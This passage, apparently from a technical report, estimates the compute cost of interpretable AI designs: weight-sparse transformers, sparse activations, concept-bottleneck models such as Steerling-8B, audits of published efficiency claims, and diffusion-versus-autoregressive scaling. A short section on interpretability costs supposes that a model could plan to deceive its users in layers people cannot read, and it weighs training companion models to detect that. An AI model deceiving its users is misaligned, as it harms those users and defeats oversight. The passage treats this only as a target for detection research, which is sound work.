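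The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks to test how readable they were. One task was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, the team looked for the smallest *circuit*, the part of the network that can do the task while every other neuron is frozen at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models with the same training loss. When the team froze only the circuit's neurons, the model did much worse, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

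The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it was, and an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) carries that information to the end of the string. In another task, which required tracking how deeply a list was nested, the team found that the model averaged a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a mistake from the mechanism shows a much stronger kind of understanding than giving a neuron a plausible label.

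Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and use than dense models of comparable capability. This estimate excludes researchers' time. The team spent about a researcher-day on each circuit it interpreted by hand, so at that rate a model with 10,000 such circuits would take about 40 researcher-years to interpret.

### Hardware built for dense matrices

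If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, a chip that treats the matrix as dense wastes 999 of every 1,000 multiplications. That waste alone could account for the whole factor. The hardware determines how much of it a developer could recover.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose circuits, which can skip zeros. With one nonzero weight in 1,000, the general-purpose circuits would do 1,000 times fewer multiplications at about one-sixteenth the speed, so they should finish about 60 times sooner. In theory, they should be faster whenever fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory takes extra time. If the break-even point is 1%, the speedup at one nonzero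 weight in 1,000 is about 10 times instead of 60.

That gain applies to using a finished model. In training, each matrix of weights takes part in three multiplications of about the same size, which compute the layer's output, pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and work out how each weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices, because a weight that is now zero might need to replace one that isn't. If the first two become 10 times faster and the third doesn't change, training still takes 40% of the original time. Even if the first two took no time, training would take a third of the original time.

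Gao and colleagues thought they could reduce the third multiplication by estimating which weights will survive, or by revising the choice only occasionally, but they had not yet made this work. Adam, the method that adjusts the weights during training, was another problem because it keeps running averages for every weight, including the zeros. When they kept the averages only for the most important weights, the models learned noticeably worse.

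Some of the other inefficiencies look more temporary. Many neurons in the sparse models stop responding to anything, which wastes training. Autoencoders had the same problem. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of their features went dead, but the earlier OpenAI team got the share down to 7% in its largest autoencoder. A similar fix might work for the sparse models. These models also begin dense and lose their weights gradually over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest ones, so a chip built for sparse models would help little until late in the run. In some trials, a much quicker transition gave a similar final training loss.

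The team mostly trained with ordinary dense operations, because its training methods did not yet suit the faster sparse ones and it wanted to run experiments quickly. If the range of 100 to 1,000 describes models run that way, the estimates above would reduce it to about 10 to 100 for using a model and 40 to 400 for training one, before any improvement in dead neurons or dense gradients. Different chips could change these figures again, even with the same design.

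### Does the overhead of sparse weights grow?

Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models will probably never be nearly as efficient as dense ones. They argue that a chip can move dense matrices in regular blocks, with many arithmetic units sharing each block. In a sparse model, each scattered weight needs its own route from memory to the units that use it, and the wiring takes up space on the chip. Even a chip designed for sparse models would therefore fit fewer arithmetic units in the same area than one designed for dense models.

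This is a good reason to expect a lasting penalty for each useful multiplication, but it doesn't show that the penalty grows with the model. A switching network that connects any of n inputs to any of n outputs needs about n·log n switches, so the wiring for each connection could grow only as log n. A penalty of 16 today may well stay near 16.

The way the models improve is a better argument that the overhead will grow. Let N be the total number of weights and Z the number that are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that increasing N while holding Z fixed made their models both more capable and easier to interpret. But on dense hardware, compute depends on N, so the waste is N/Z. Doubling the network's width quadruples N and, if Z doesn't change, the waste too. The dense third of training grows in the same way, even on a chip that skips zeros perfectly. A developer who always keeps one weight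 in 1,000 nonzero would avoid this growth, but might have to accept a less readable model.

The published factor is a range with a tenfold spread and no scaling law, so it doesn't show how the overhead changes with scale. If the overhead does grow, it could take a 100,000-fold increase in compute to rise tenfold, and the experiments covered a far smaller range. The team also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both that limit and the heavy use of compute as open problems.

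Even a constant factor of this size would rule out a frontier model. Gao and colleagues instead hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3. At 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's original training compute, a GPT-3-level sparse model would take 3×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶ operations, or fewer if a dense model can now match GPT-3 with less compute than GPT-3 used.

### How much of a sparse model people can read

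Small circuits for 20 chosen tasks don't show that the rest of the network is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore removed individual weights, one at a time, and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers checked the rule on new text.

A short rule reliably described 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model. In two models with the same architecture that Drori trained on simple stories in 2026, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. In Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text, it was 0.4%. Sparse training thus raised the share of readable weights about sixfold in the matched pair, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still had no short, reliable description. The test is strict, since a weight could have a clear role that takes more than a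 short rule to describe. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed.

Drori's sparse model also kept a dense output stage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say this recovers more of the performance than fully sparse training does. So some of the performance loss may come from making parts of the model sparse when people don't need to interpret them.

### Sparse activations

Korznikov and colleagues left the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active at once. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in the hidden part of each layer, but only the eight most active pass on a signal. They trained 35 small models with different widths and limits on children's stories and compared the results.

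A sparse model with eight active neurons needed a hidden layer eight times wider to match a dense model's training loss. In an automatic test, a language model described a neuron and then predicted from the description when the neuron would respond. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for the dense model's, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each layer of the sparse model needs between five and six times as many multiplications, because the non-attention part is eight times wider but the attention part stays the same. If the chip skips the inactive neurons when it computes the output, the figure falls to about three. It can't easily fall further, since the model has to compute every neuron's input to find the eight largest. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few of their component networks at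 a time, already widen the non-attention part by 8 to 64 times with little extra computation. But those models choose which components to use before computing the neurons inside them, and this design does not.

They also fitted a formula to the training losses:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Here M is the width relative to the model's internal signal and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 requires 2.3 times the width to keep L the same. This factor compares two sparse models, so it is not directly comparable to the factor of eight, which compares a sparse model with a dense one.

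By this formula, the extra width is a constant overhead, because the effect of K doesn't depend on M. The evidence for this is weaker than the good fit suggests. The measured training losses typically differ by about 1% from any pattern in which width and sparsity act separately. With an exponent of 0.038, a 1% change in training loss corresponds to a 30% change in width, so a slowly growing overhead could easily go undetected. At the largest width and strictest limit, 23% of the neurons were dead, which suggests that adding width alone will eventually stop working.

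### Concept-bottleneck language models

A *concept-bottleneck model* scores its input on a list of named concepts, then predicts from the scores. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the strict form tends to lose accuracy because the list leaves out information the task needs. Newer designs add a channel for information the list doesn't cover.

The largest such language model available to the public in August 2026 was Steerling-8B, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026). Madsen and colleagues built it, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, at the company Guide Labs. Just before the model chooses words, a concept module splits its internal signal into three parts:

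signal = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The model has 33,732 known concepts, each with a name and a description, and learns another 101,196 during training. The residual holds whatever is left. Because the final step is a sum, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to each word and strengthen or suppress a concept.

Madsen and colleagues say that this imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale. The drawbacks to consider are the extra operations and any loss in prediction quality.

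The extra operations are easy to count. For a fixed list of concepts, the module grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. By Madsen and colleagues' formula, the module nearly triples the compute per token in their smallest model but adds only about 3% at 8 billion parameters. As the model grows, this part of the overhead shrinks towards zero, which Christiano's standard requires. Small experiments can badly overstate it. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, a 2026 comparison, the concept designs had 17% to 132% more parameters than a baseline of 4.2 million, but those percentages are a poor guide to the overhead in a large model.

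However, this calculation depends on a fixed list of concepts, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions. With a million known concepts, the module would roughly double the compute per token at Steerling-8B's size.

The harm to predictions is harder to measure. Madsen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to standard language models and diffusion models, with and without the concept module. With the module, the exponent rose from 0.060 to 0.070 for the standard models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the diffusion models. Taken literally, these figures mean that the interpretable designs improve faster with scale and eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues don't believe this. They attribute the steeper curves to the smallest models, in which the module takes up most of the parameters and makes the results look unusually bad. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the fits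 don't show the true exponent for large models.

The fitted floors also don't show whether the module adds a constant overhead or lowers the ceiling. Adding it lowered the floor from 1.86 to 1.19 for standard models, which would implausibly mean that concept labels make text two-thirds of a nat more predictable. For the diffusion models with the module, the 90% confidence interval for the floor runs from about 0.1 to 2.5. A difference of a tenth of a nat can be enough to separate the two explanations. Each curve is also fitted to four compute budgets. Madsen and colleagues describe the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude, but the budgets they list span a factor of 31 for models with the module and 17 for those without it.

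They then used the small models to predict the training loss of Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times more compute than the largest budget in the fit. They predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. At the fitted exponent, this difference corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute, or more if part of the loss is irreducible. The prediction is fairly good for such a long extrapolation, but it shows only that interpretable models scale predictably. Such models could still need much more compute than standard ones to perform as well.

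### Steerling-8B and its rivals

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times more compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests, about 11% lower than the other models' average of 57.8%. The other models' scores ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%.

Besides lacking the concept module, these other models were trained on different data from Steerling-8B, which matters a great deal on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A short extra training run on a mixture rich in mathematics raised Steerling-8B's GSM8K score from 14% to 44%. The two models it beat on average, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, scored 13% and 17% on that test. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B averages 52.9%, behind LLaMA2 7B at 54.0% and DeepSeek 7B at 54.6%.

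Other parts of the comparison probably make the module look worse than it is. In an experiment with a smaller model, the team had chosen a training schedule that hid more and more of the text, and it seemed harmless. In the full run, the schedule appears to have lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, though a later training stage reversed much of the drop. A mistake like this lowers an unfamiliar design's score for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Weak baselines can have the opposite effect and make a new design look better than it is.

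The gap was wider after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA 8B, which is also a diffusion model. The concept module may have contributed, but so may differences in data, compute and later training. Measuring the module's effect would require training the same 8-billion-parameter model without it on the same data.

A concept model can be made more cheaply by inserting a layer of concepts into a finished language model. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes how to do this without adding learned parameters, and reports that the model performs as well as before. As with distillation, the low cost depends on someone having already paid to train the standard model.

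### The cost depends on what has to be readable

Steerling-8B's module adds little overhead largely because it makes little of the computation readable. A user can follow the last step, from concepts to words, but the 32 layers that decide which concepts apply are still an ordinary network. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of the model's output before instruction training, but this figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no names. The other 12% passes through the residual. When the team removed the residual from a smaller model, so that concepts accounted for all of its output, its score on a test of everyday reasoning settled at about 31% instead of 36%, and its training loss stayed well above the original's.

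The designs in the table differ at least as much in what a person can read as in what they cost.

| Design | What a person can read | Measured or estimated cost | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's rule list | the whole model | none found | one table of criminal records |
| Steerling-8B | the step from concepts to words | about 3% more compute per token, plus an unknown effect on training loss | 8 billion parameters |
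| Korznikov and colleagues' sparse activations | single neurons | 5 to 6 times the multiplications per layer | 5 layers, children's stories |
| Autoencoder in GPT-4 | features at one layer | performance of a model with a tenth of the compute | GPT-4, texts of 64 tokens |
| Weight-sparse transformers | whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | tens of millions of nonzero weights |

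The cost of interpretable AI can therefore be 3% or 100,000%, depending on what needs to be explained. A bank that must give reasons for refusing a loan may need only the rule list. An engineer who wants to remove a topic from a chatbot's answers might need only named concepts at the last step. But if the worry is that a model could be planning to deceive its users, the planning would presumably happen in the layers that Steerling-8B leaves unexplained, so the relevant cost is closer to that of the weight-sparse models.

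A developer could also use less compute by trying to understand only part of the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark had opened a string and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They suggest training such a companion only on a narrow and important set of situations, such as those involving deception. Suppose the companion only has to be as capable as a dense model trained with a thousandth of the main model's compute. If training the companion takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training that small dense model, it would add 10% to 100% to the main model's training compute. Nobody has shown that such a weak companion could follow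 what a frontier model does when it deceives someone.

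## Retests of published efficiency gains

Gao and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues measured how competitive their own interpretable models were. This is normal in machine learning. *Position* (2024), a critique of the field's experiments, points out that most comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, and that they usually favour it. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) attributes this to researchers putting most of their energy into their own method. Outsiders can check for this by rerunning both designs in a comparison with equal *tuning*, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate.

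### Old designs with better settings

The LSTM (long short-term memory), a language-model design from 1997, seemed outdated by 2016. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, the best published LSTM with about 28 million parameters had a perplexity of 69.0 (lower is better). Two newer designs of similar size had done better, with the Recurrent Highway Network reaching 65.4 and a design found by automated search reaching 64.0. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested all three with an automatic tuner, which needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. With 24 million parameters each, the LSTM reached 58.3, the design found by search 59.7 and the highway network 62.2.

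Retuning improved the LSTM by almost 11 points and the highway network by only 3. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more during development, which is nearly unavoidable.

Weak baselines can also spread from paper to paper. In metric learning, where a network is trained to recognise which images are similar, many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of a 2006 method. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 13 training objectives, giving each 50 rounds of automatic tuning. On three sets of images, the newer methods found the right top match at most 7% more often than the 2006 method.

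Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper that used only a small fraction of the possible image pairs in each batch. In a batch of 32 images, it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the old method.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67% of the papers examined still gave at least one method a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. Retests of LoRA, which adapts a language model by training small add-on matrices, show how a badly chosen setting can make a method look worse than it is. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA+, which trains one of the matrices at 16 times the base learning rate, beats plain LoRA when the base rate is low, but its lead shrinks as the base rate approaches the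 best one for plain LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that in a retest of ten LoRA methods with properly tuned learning rates, plain LoRA often matched or beat the others.

### Modifications of the transformer

Tuning every design separately takes a lot of compute, so some audits use the same settings for all of them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 modifications of a transformer with 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement, although the original papers had generally reported one. Most of those that helped were small changes, added parameters, slowed the model down, or had been developed in the codebase used for the tests.

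Even the successful changes improved efficiency by only small factors. The best new activation function lowered the training loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and the best modification overall, a mixture-of-experts model, lowered it to 1.758. If loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.06 and no floor, these gains are equivalent to using about 1.6 and 2.1 times the compute.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 20 newer modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters, again without tuning each one. Six seemed to help, eight made no clear difference and six did harm. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two modifications still showed a significant gain. The better one raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. Training with the other broke down in all three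 attempts at 3 billion parameters, a failure that testing only at 1.2 billion would have missed.

Zhao and colleagues also found a modification that would have looked acceptable if judged only by loss on held-out text. The modified model replaced the softmax in the attention mechanism with a simpler function, and its loss was only 2.4% above the standard model's, a gap of about 1.5 times in compute by the same conversion. But its average test score was 32%, compared with 48% for the standard model.

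### Optimisers

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns a model's error signal into changes to its weights. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models. Inventors of alternatives had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of these alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they tuned one setting at a time until no change improved the result, at six combinations of model size and amount of data. They then retuned the most sensitive settings at six more combinations and extrapolated the best values to the largest model.

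Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times faster than a tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the fastest was only about 1.1 times faster. Many earlier comparisons had used AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3. Changing the learning rate alone could make AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, which is enough to explain a claimed doubling in speed.

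The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 suggested that the advantage would disappear in larger models. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimiser thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then used rules derived for that optimiser to adjust its settings for larger models. Muon and two other optimisers were still about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team instead adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

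An advantage can therefore look constant or shrinking depending on how the experimenter adjusts the settings as models get larger. Qiu and colleagues suspected this was the main reason for the conflicting results, though differences between the experiments make that hard to confirm. More recent evidence from larger models supports them. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens at Nvidia, and Muon consistently did better than AdamW.

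The ranking also depends on what the experimenter holds equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser on small models. With equal data, Muon won all 20 final comparisons. With equal training time, AdamW was 3% to 7% better on the two language models, because the version of Muon they used processed text less than half as fast as AdamW. Better software could change that result without any change to the method.

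### Errors of a hundred or more

Some researchers use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than conventional numerical methods do. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional method, and judged that 60 of them had used a weak baseline. They re-ran ten results with a stronger baseline. In nine cases, it was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the neural network. The table shows five of the ten.

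| Equation | Published result | Result with a stronger baseline | Size of the error | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster | about 140 | unequal accuracy |
| Advection (transport by a current) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower | 240 | unequal accuracy |
| Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower | 10,000 | unequal accuracy |
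| Burgers' equation, another method | 4 to 8 times fewer grid values | 2 to 4 times fewer | 2 | inefficient solver |
| Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower | 420 to 6,000 | inefficient solver |

Unequal accuracy matters so much because a conventional solver can easily be made faster by making it less accurate. The solver divides the fluid into a grid of cells. In two dimensions, doubling the width of the cells cuts their number to a quarter and often allows time steps twice as long, in which case the solver does an eighth of the work. Cells eight times as wide would in that case cut the work by a factor of 512. If a neural network is only as accurate as the solver on this coarse grid, comparing it with the solver on the fine grid overstates its speed advantage by the same factor.

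### Publishing only the wins

Negative results seldom appear in this literature. In a random sample of papers, McGreivy and Hakim found 232 abstracts that mentioned how well a method had worked. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. They also examined 60 papers about a type of neural network known to be slower than conventional solvers. Only 8% of those papers' abstracts compared the two speeds, versus 80% for the 76 papers that claimed to beat conventional solvers.

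Selective publication can make a useless modification look like an improvement, even when tuning is fair. In repeated runs by Narang and colleagues, the standard transformer's training loss had a standard deviation of about 0.2%. If 20 teams each test a modification that does nothing, and only the team with the lowest loss publishes, that loss will typically be about 0.4% below average. This looks like a 7% saving in compute if the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.06. If uneven tuning raises the standard deviation to 1%, the published modification will typically look almost 1.4 times as efficient as the standard design.

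*Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) describes a case in which researchers measured gains against accuracies stored in a library of image models. When they retrained the baselines, only about a fifth of the gain remained. The stored figures tended to understate the baseline more where the gain had seemed larger, so selecting the most impressive gains would also have selected the most understated baselines. Adding more comparisons helps. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reports that new methods for choosing which columns of a data set to use win less often as the number of data sets or rival methods rises.

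### Why most of the errors are smaller than ten

These audits are evidence against errors of ten times or more in estimates for changes within one family of designs. Muon's claimed advantage of 2 times fell to 1.1 in the least favourable retest, an error of a factor of 1.8. The metric-learning papers overstated accuracy gains by a factor of about two. Most such errors are between one and three times, though some are larger. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes a small program for graphics chips that ran 10.6 times faster than a naive first version but only 2.03 times faster than a reasonable baseline, an error of a factor of about five.

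Two optimisers can train the same network on the same data and hardware, so many mistakes affect both and cancel out. The remaining error comes mostly from differences in tuning, and the largest that Wen and colleagues described was a factor of two. A neural network and a conventional fluid solver share almost nothing, so mistakes in comparing them are less likely to cancel. McGreivy and Hakim partly blamed the errors on machine-learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods and on a shortage of benchmarks showing which solver was fastest. The large errors arose when researchers compared systems of different quality, or chose a weak method to represent a field that was not their own.

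Estimates for safer AI designs can resemble either case. Madsen and colleagues added a concept module to an otherwise ordinary network, so comparing it with the same network trained without the module should give a fairly accurate estimate. Scientist AI and a language-model agent would differ in training method, data and the tasks they can do. Someone comparing their efficiency would first have to decide what counts as equal performance, and could be off by as much as the fluid researchers were.

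### When the alternative is the untuned design

Researchers who invent an optimiser want it to outperform its rivals, so they tune it more carefully. A safer design that few people work on can be undertuned compared with a rival that has had years of tuning. A neutral tester doesn't necessarily correct these imbalances by giving both designs the same number of trials. Suppose one design has three settings and another has eight, with five possible values for each setting. Then 125 trials cover every combination for the first design but only 0.03% of the combinations for the second.

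*Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) reports a retest of methods for learning from linked tables, with a standard tuning budget. RelGNN, a method with a huge number of possible configurations, scored nearly 450 Elo points below its inventors' own results. In a game, a gap that size would mean losing about 93% of the time. The testers thought the main cause was probably that their tuning budget was too small for this method, though they had also had to rewrite its code.

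Limited tuning hurts Muon more than AdamW. When Akhtar and colleagues simulated trying one random combination of settings, Muon's results were on average 13.7% worse than its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten combinations, both were within 1% of their best.

Narang and colleagues had defended their use of fixed settings by arguing that a useful modification should not need special ones. But they also tried to improve the results of one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With the shared settings, its training loss early in training was 2.40, against 2.182 for the standard transformer. At an exponent of 0.06, that gap equals about a fivefold difference in compute, leaving aside differences in compute per training step. They then tried 25 other configurations, and the best reached 2.265, which reduces the gap to about twofold. Only two of the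 25 had a lower loss than the first attempt. A team that tried ten of them at random would have missed both about a third of the time, and would then have reported the fivefold gap.

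## Scaling laws compared: diffusion versus autoregressive language models

Better tuning cut the Universal Transformer's gap from fivefold to twofold. Estimates for another alternative, the *diffusion language model*, have fallen much further, from 64 times the standard design's compute in 2023 to 3 times in 2026. Developers want diffusion models mainly for their speed, although Guide Labs also used the design for its interpretable model, Steerling-8B. Several teams have fitted scaling laws to diffusion models, so we can work out how much of the fall came from better models and how much from better measurement.

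### Two ways to write a text

A standard language model is *autoregressive*, meaning it writes from left to right, predicting each token from the ones before it. A *masked diffusion* model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the tokens on both sides of each blank. To train one, researchers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and have the model predict them. A *continuous* diffusion model represents each token as a list of numbers and learns to remove random noise added to those numbers.

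Diffusion models save time by filling in several blanks per pass. Wang and colleagues cite open diffusion models that write about 2.5 times as fast as standard models of similar accuracy, and companies that report speeds up to 10 times as fast. But training a diffusion model takes more compute. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggested two reasons in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. A diffusion model learns to predict tokens in many different orders, while a standard model learns only one. A diffusion model also learns only from the hidden tokens, which on average are half of the text.

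### Fixed-compute sweeps

A fair comparison has to give each design its best model size, so Wang and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each compute budget, a method from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10¹⁹ operations can train a model with 85 million parameters on about 20 billion tokens, or one with 944 million parameters on fewer than 2 billion. At this budget, the standard design's held-out loss (loss on text kept out of the training data) was 2.74 with 231 million parameters. The loss was higher with 85 million parameters (2.79), because the model had too little capacity, and with 944 million (2.80), because the model was trained on too little text.

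Masked diffusion did best at a smaller size than the autoregressive model, with a held-out loss of 3.21 at 142 million parameters and 3.32 at 231 million. An experimenter who trained both designs at the autoregressive model's best size would therefore overstate the compute diffusion needs by a factor of about 1.7.

The six-operations rule also leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares tokens with one another, which can distort the result. A masked diffusion model compares every token with every other, while a standard model compares each token only with earlier ones. At 268 million parameters, leaving out attention understates diffusion's compute by about 10% more than the standard design's. Wang and colleagues counted the attention operations exactly.

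Researchers can calculate the compute multiplier from the two designs' fitted lines by starting from either design's loss. Wang and colleagues started from the diffusion model's held-out loss at 10²⁰ operations and calculated how much compute the standard design needed to match it. This gave a multiplier of 12.8 for their masked model. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had started from the standard model's held-out loss and extended the diffusion line until it reached the same loss. On Wang and colleagues' data, that method gives 10.5.

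### From 64 times to 3 times

In *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023) compared continuous diffusion models with autoregressive models at budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Both kinds of model improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the researchers concluded that diffusion needed about 64 times the compute to match autoregressive models "regardless of scale". They hoped engineering work would reduce this factor, since nobody had yet tried hard to make diffusion training efficient.

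In their experiments, halving the compute raised the model's held-out loss from 3.89 to 4.01. Representing tokens with fixed lists of numbers instead of learned ones raised it to 4.54. If each further halving raised the loss by the same proportion, learning those numbers lowered the loss as much as using about 30 times more compute.

Nie and colleagues studied masked diffusion at training budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and found that it needed 16 times as much compute to match autoregressive models. People quoted that figure as a property of masked diffusion in general. A later paper, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reports that a simpler training objective makes masked diffusion about 12% more efficient.

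Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, gave the 2023 design the network architecture of newer diffusion models and tested it on the same text as its rivals, with nearly the same settings. It now needed 20 times the standard design's compute, instead of 64 times. In the same tests, masked diffusion with the simpler objective needed 14 times as much compute as the standard design, and a third kind of diffusion, which replaces tokens with random other tokens instead of blanks, needed 22 times as much.

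Wang and colleagues then did about 1,700 training runs to find out where the figure of 16 came from. They changed one thing at a time and scored every diffusion model in two ways.

| Diffusion design | Multiplier, old scoring | Multiplier, exact scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion over the whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, encoder–decoder | 12.0 | 7.8 |
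| Blocks of 16, encoder–decoder | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8, encoder–decoder | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, encoder–decoder | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The old scoring averages the held-out loss over random orders of filling in the blanks. When generating text, a diffusion model usually fills in whichever blank it is most confident about next. Exact scoring follows that order and records the probability the model gives to each correct token. The models in the first row are the same under both methods, so the 1.4-fold fall from 17.8 to 12.8 comes from correcting a measurement error.

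The other changes are to the model's design. A block model writes text in blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. The simple version processes the text twice in every training step, once with blanks and once without. The encoder–decoder version saves compute because it uses one part of the network to process the finished text and another to fill in the blanks.

### Better measurement and better designs

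The multiplier falls by a factor of 5.9 from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Exact scoring accounts for a factor of 1.4, blocks of 32 tokens for 1.3, the encoder–decoder for 1.2, and shrinking the blocks from 32 tokens to 4 for 2.6. The largest reduction came from making the alternative more like the standard design, since with one token per block it would be an autoregressive model.

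Smaller blocks also limit generation speed, which is one reason to use diffusion. A model with blocks of 4 can fill in at most 4 tokens per pass, while one with blocks of 32 can in principle fill in 32. Wang and colleagues treated blocks of 8 to 32 as the practical range for fast generation and included 4 as a reference point, though a few released models use blocks of 4. For a developer who wants speed, the relevant multiplier is between 4.6 and 7.8.

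Even these figures make diffusion look slightly better than it is, because exact scoring assumes that the model fills in one token at a time. A model that fills in several at once has to predict each without seeing the others, which can make its text worse. The training multiplier and the speed gain therefore apply to somewhat different uses of the same model.

A poor measurement can also hide an improvement in the design. Moving to blocks of 32 lowered the multiplier by 25% under exact scoring but by only 7% under the old scoring. A team that relied on the old scoring might well have dropped the idea.

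The fall from 64 to 20 for continuous diffusion also came partly from a better method and partly from a change in test conditions. On another dataset, with small models and equal numbers of training steps, Yang and colleagues' update lowered perplexity from 24.4 to 22.1. With an exponent of 0.06, that equals about a 1.7-fold gain in compute. If the gain was similar in their sweep, the remaining factor of 1.9 came from the change in test conditions. So for both kinds of diffusion, measurement seems to account for less than a factor of two.

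All of these multipliers use held-out loss, which may favor one of the two designs. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* warns that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead when comparing families. *MDM-Prime-v2* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about its own plots, because each family trains on a different objective. The model in that paper represents each token as a string of binary digits and hides the digits separately. Shuffling the tokens' code numbers beforehand substantially lowered its training loss with no extra compute.

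Test scores give a much smaller multiplier for the same models. In Wang and colleagues' results, the masked diffusion model at 10²⁰ operations averaged 40.9% on eight tests. The standard design scored 40.5% at 3×10¹⁹ operations and 41.8% at 6×10¹⁹, so it would need about 3.7×10¹⁹ to match diffusion, a multiplier of roughly 2.7, compared with 12.8 by held-out loss. Small models score barely above chance on some of these tests, and an error of half a point would change the multiplier noticeably but not raise it to 12.8.

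### Extrapolating to 10²⁵ operations

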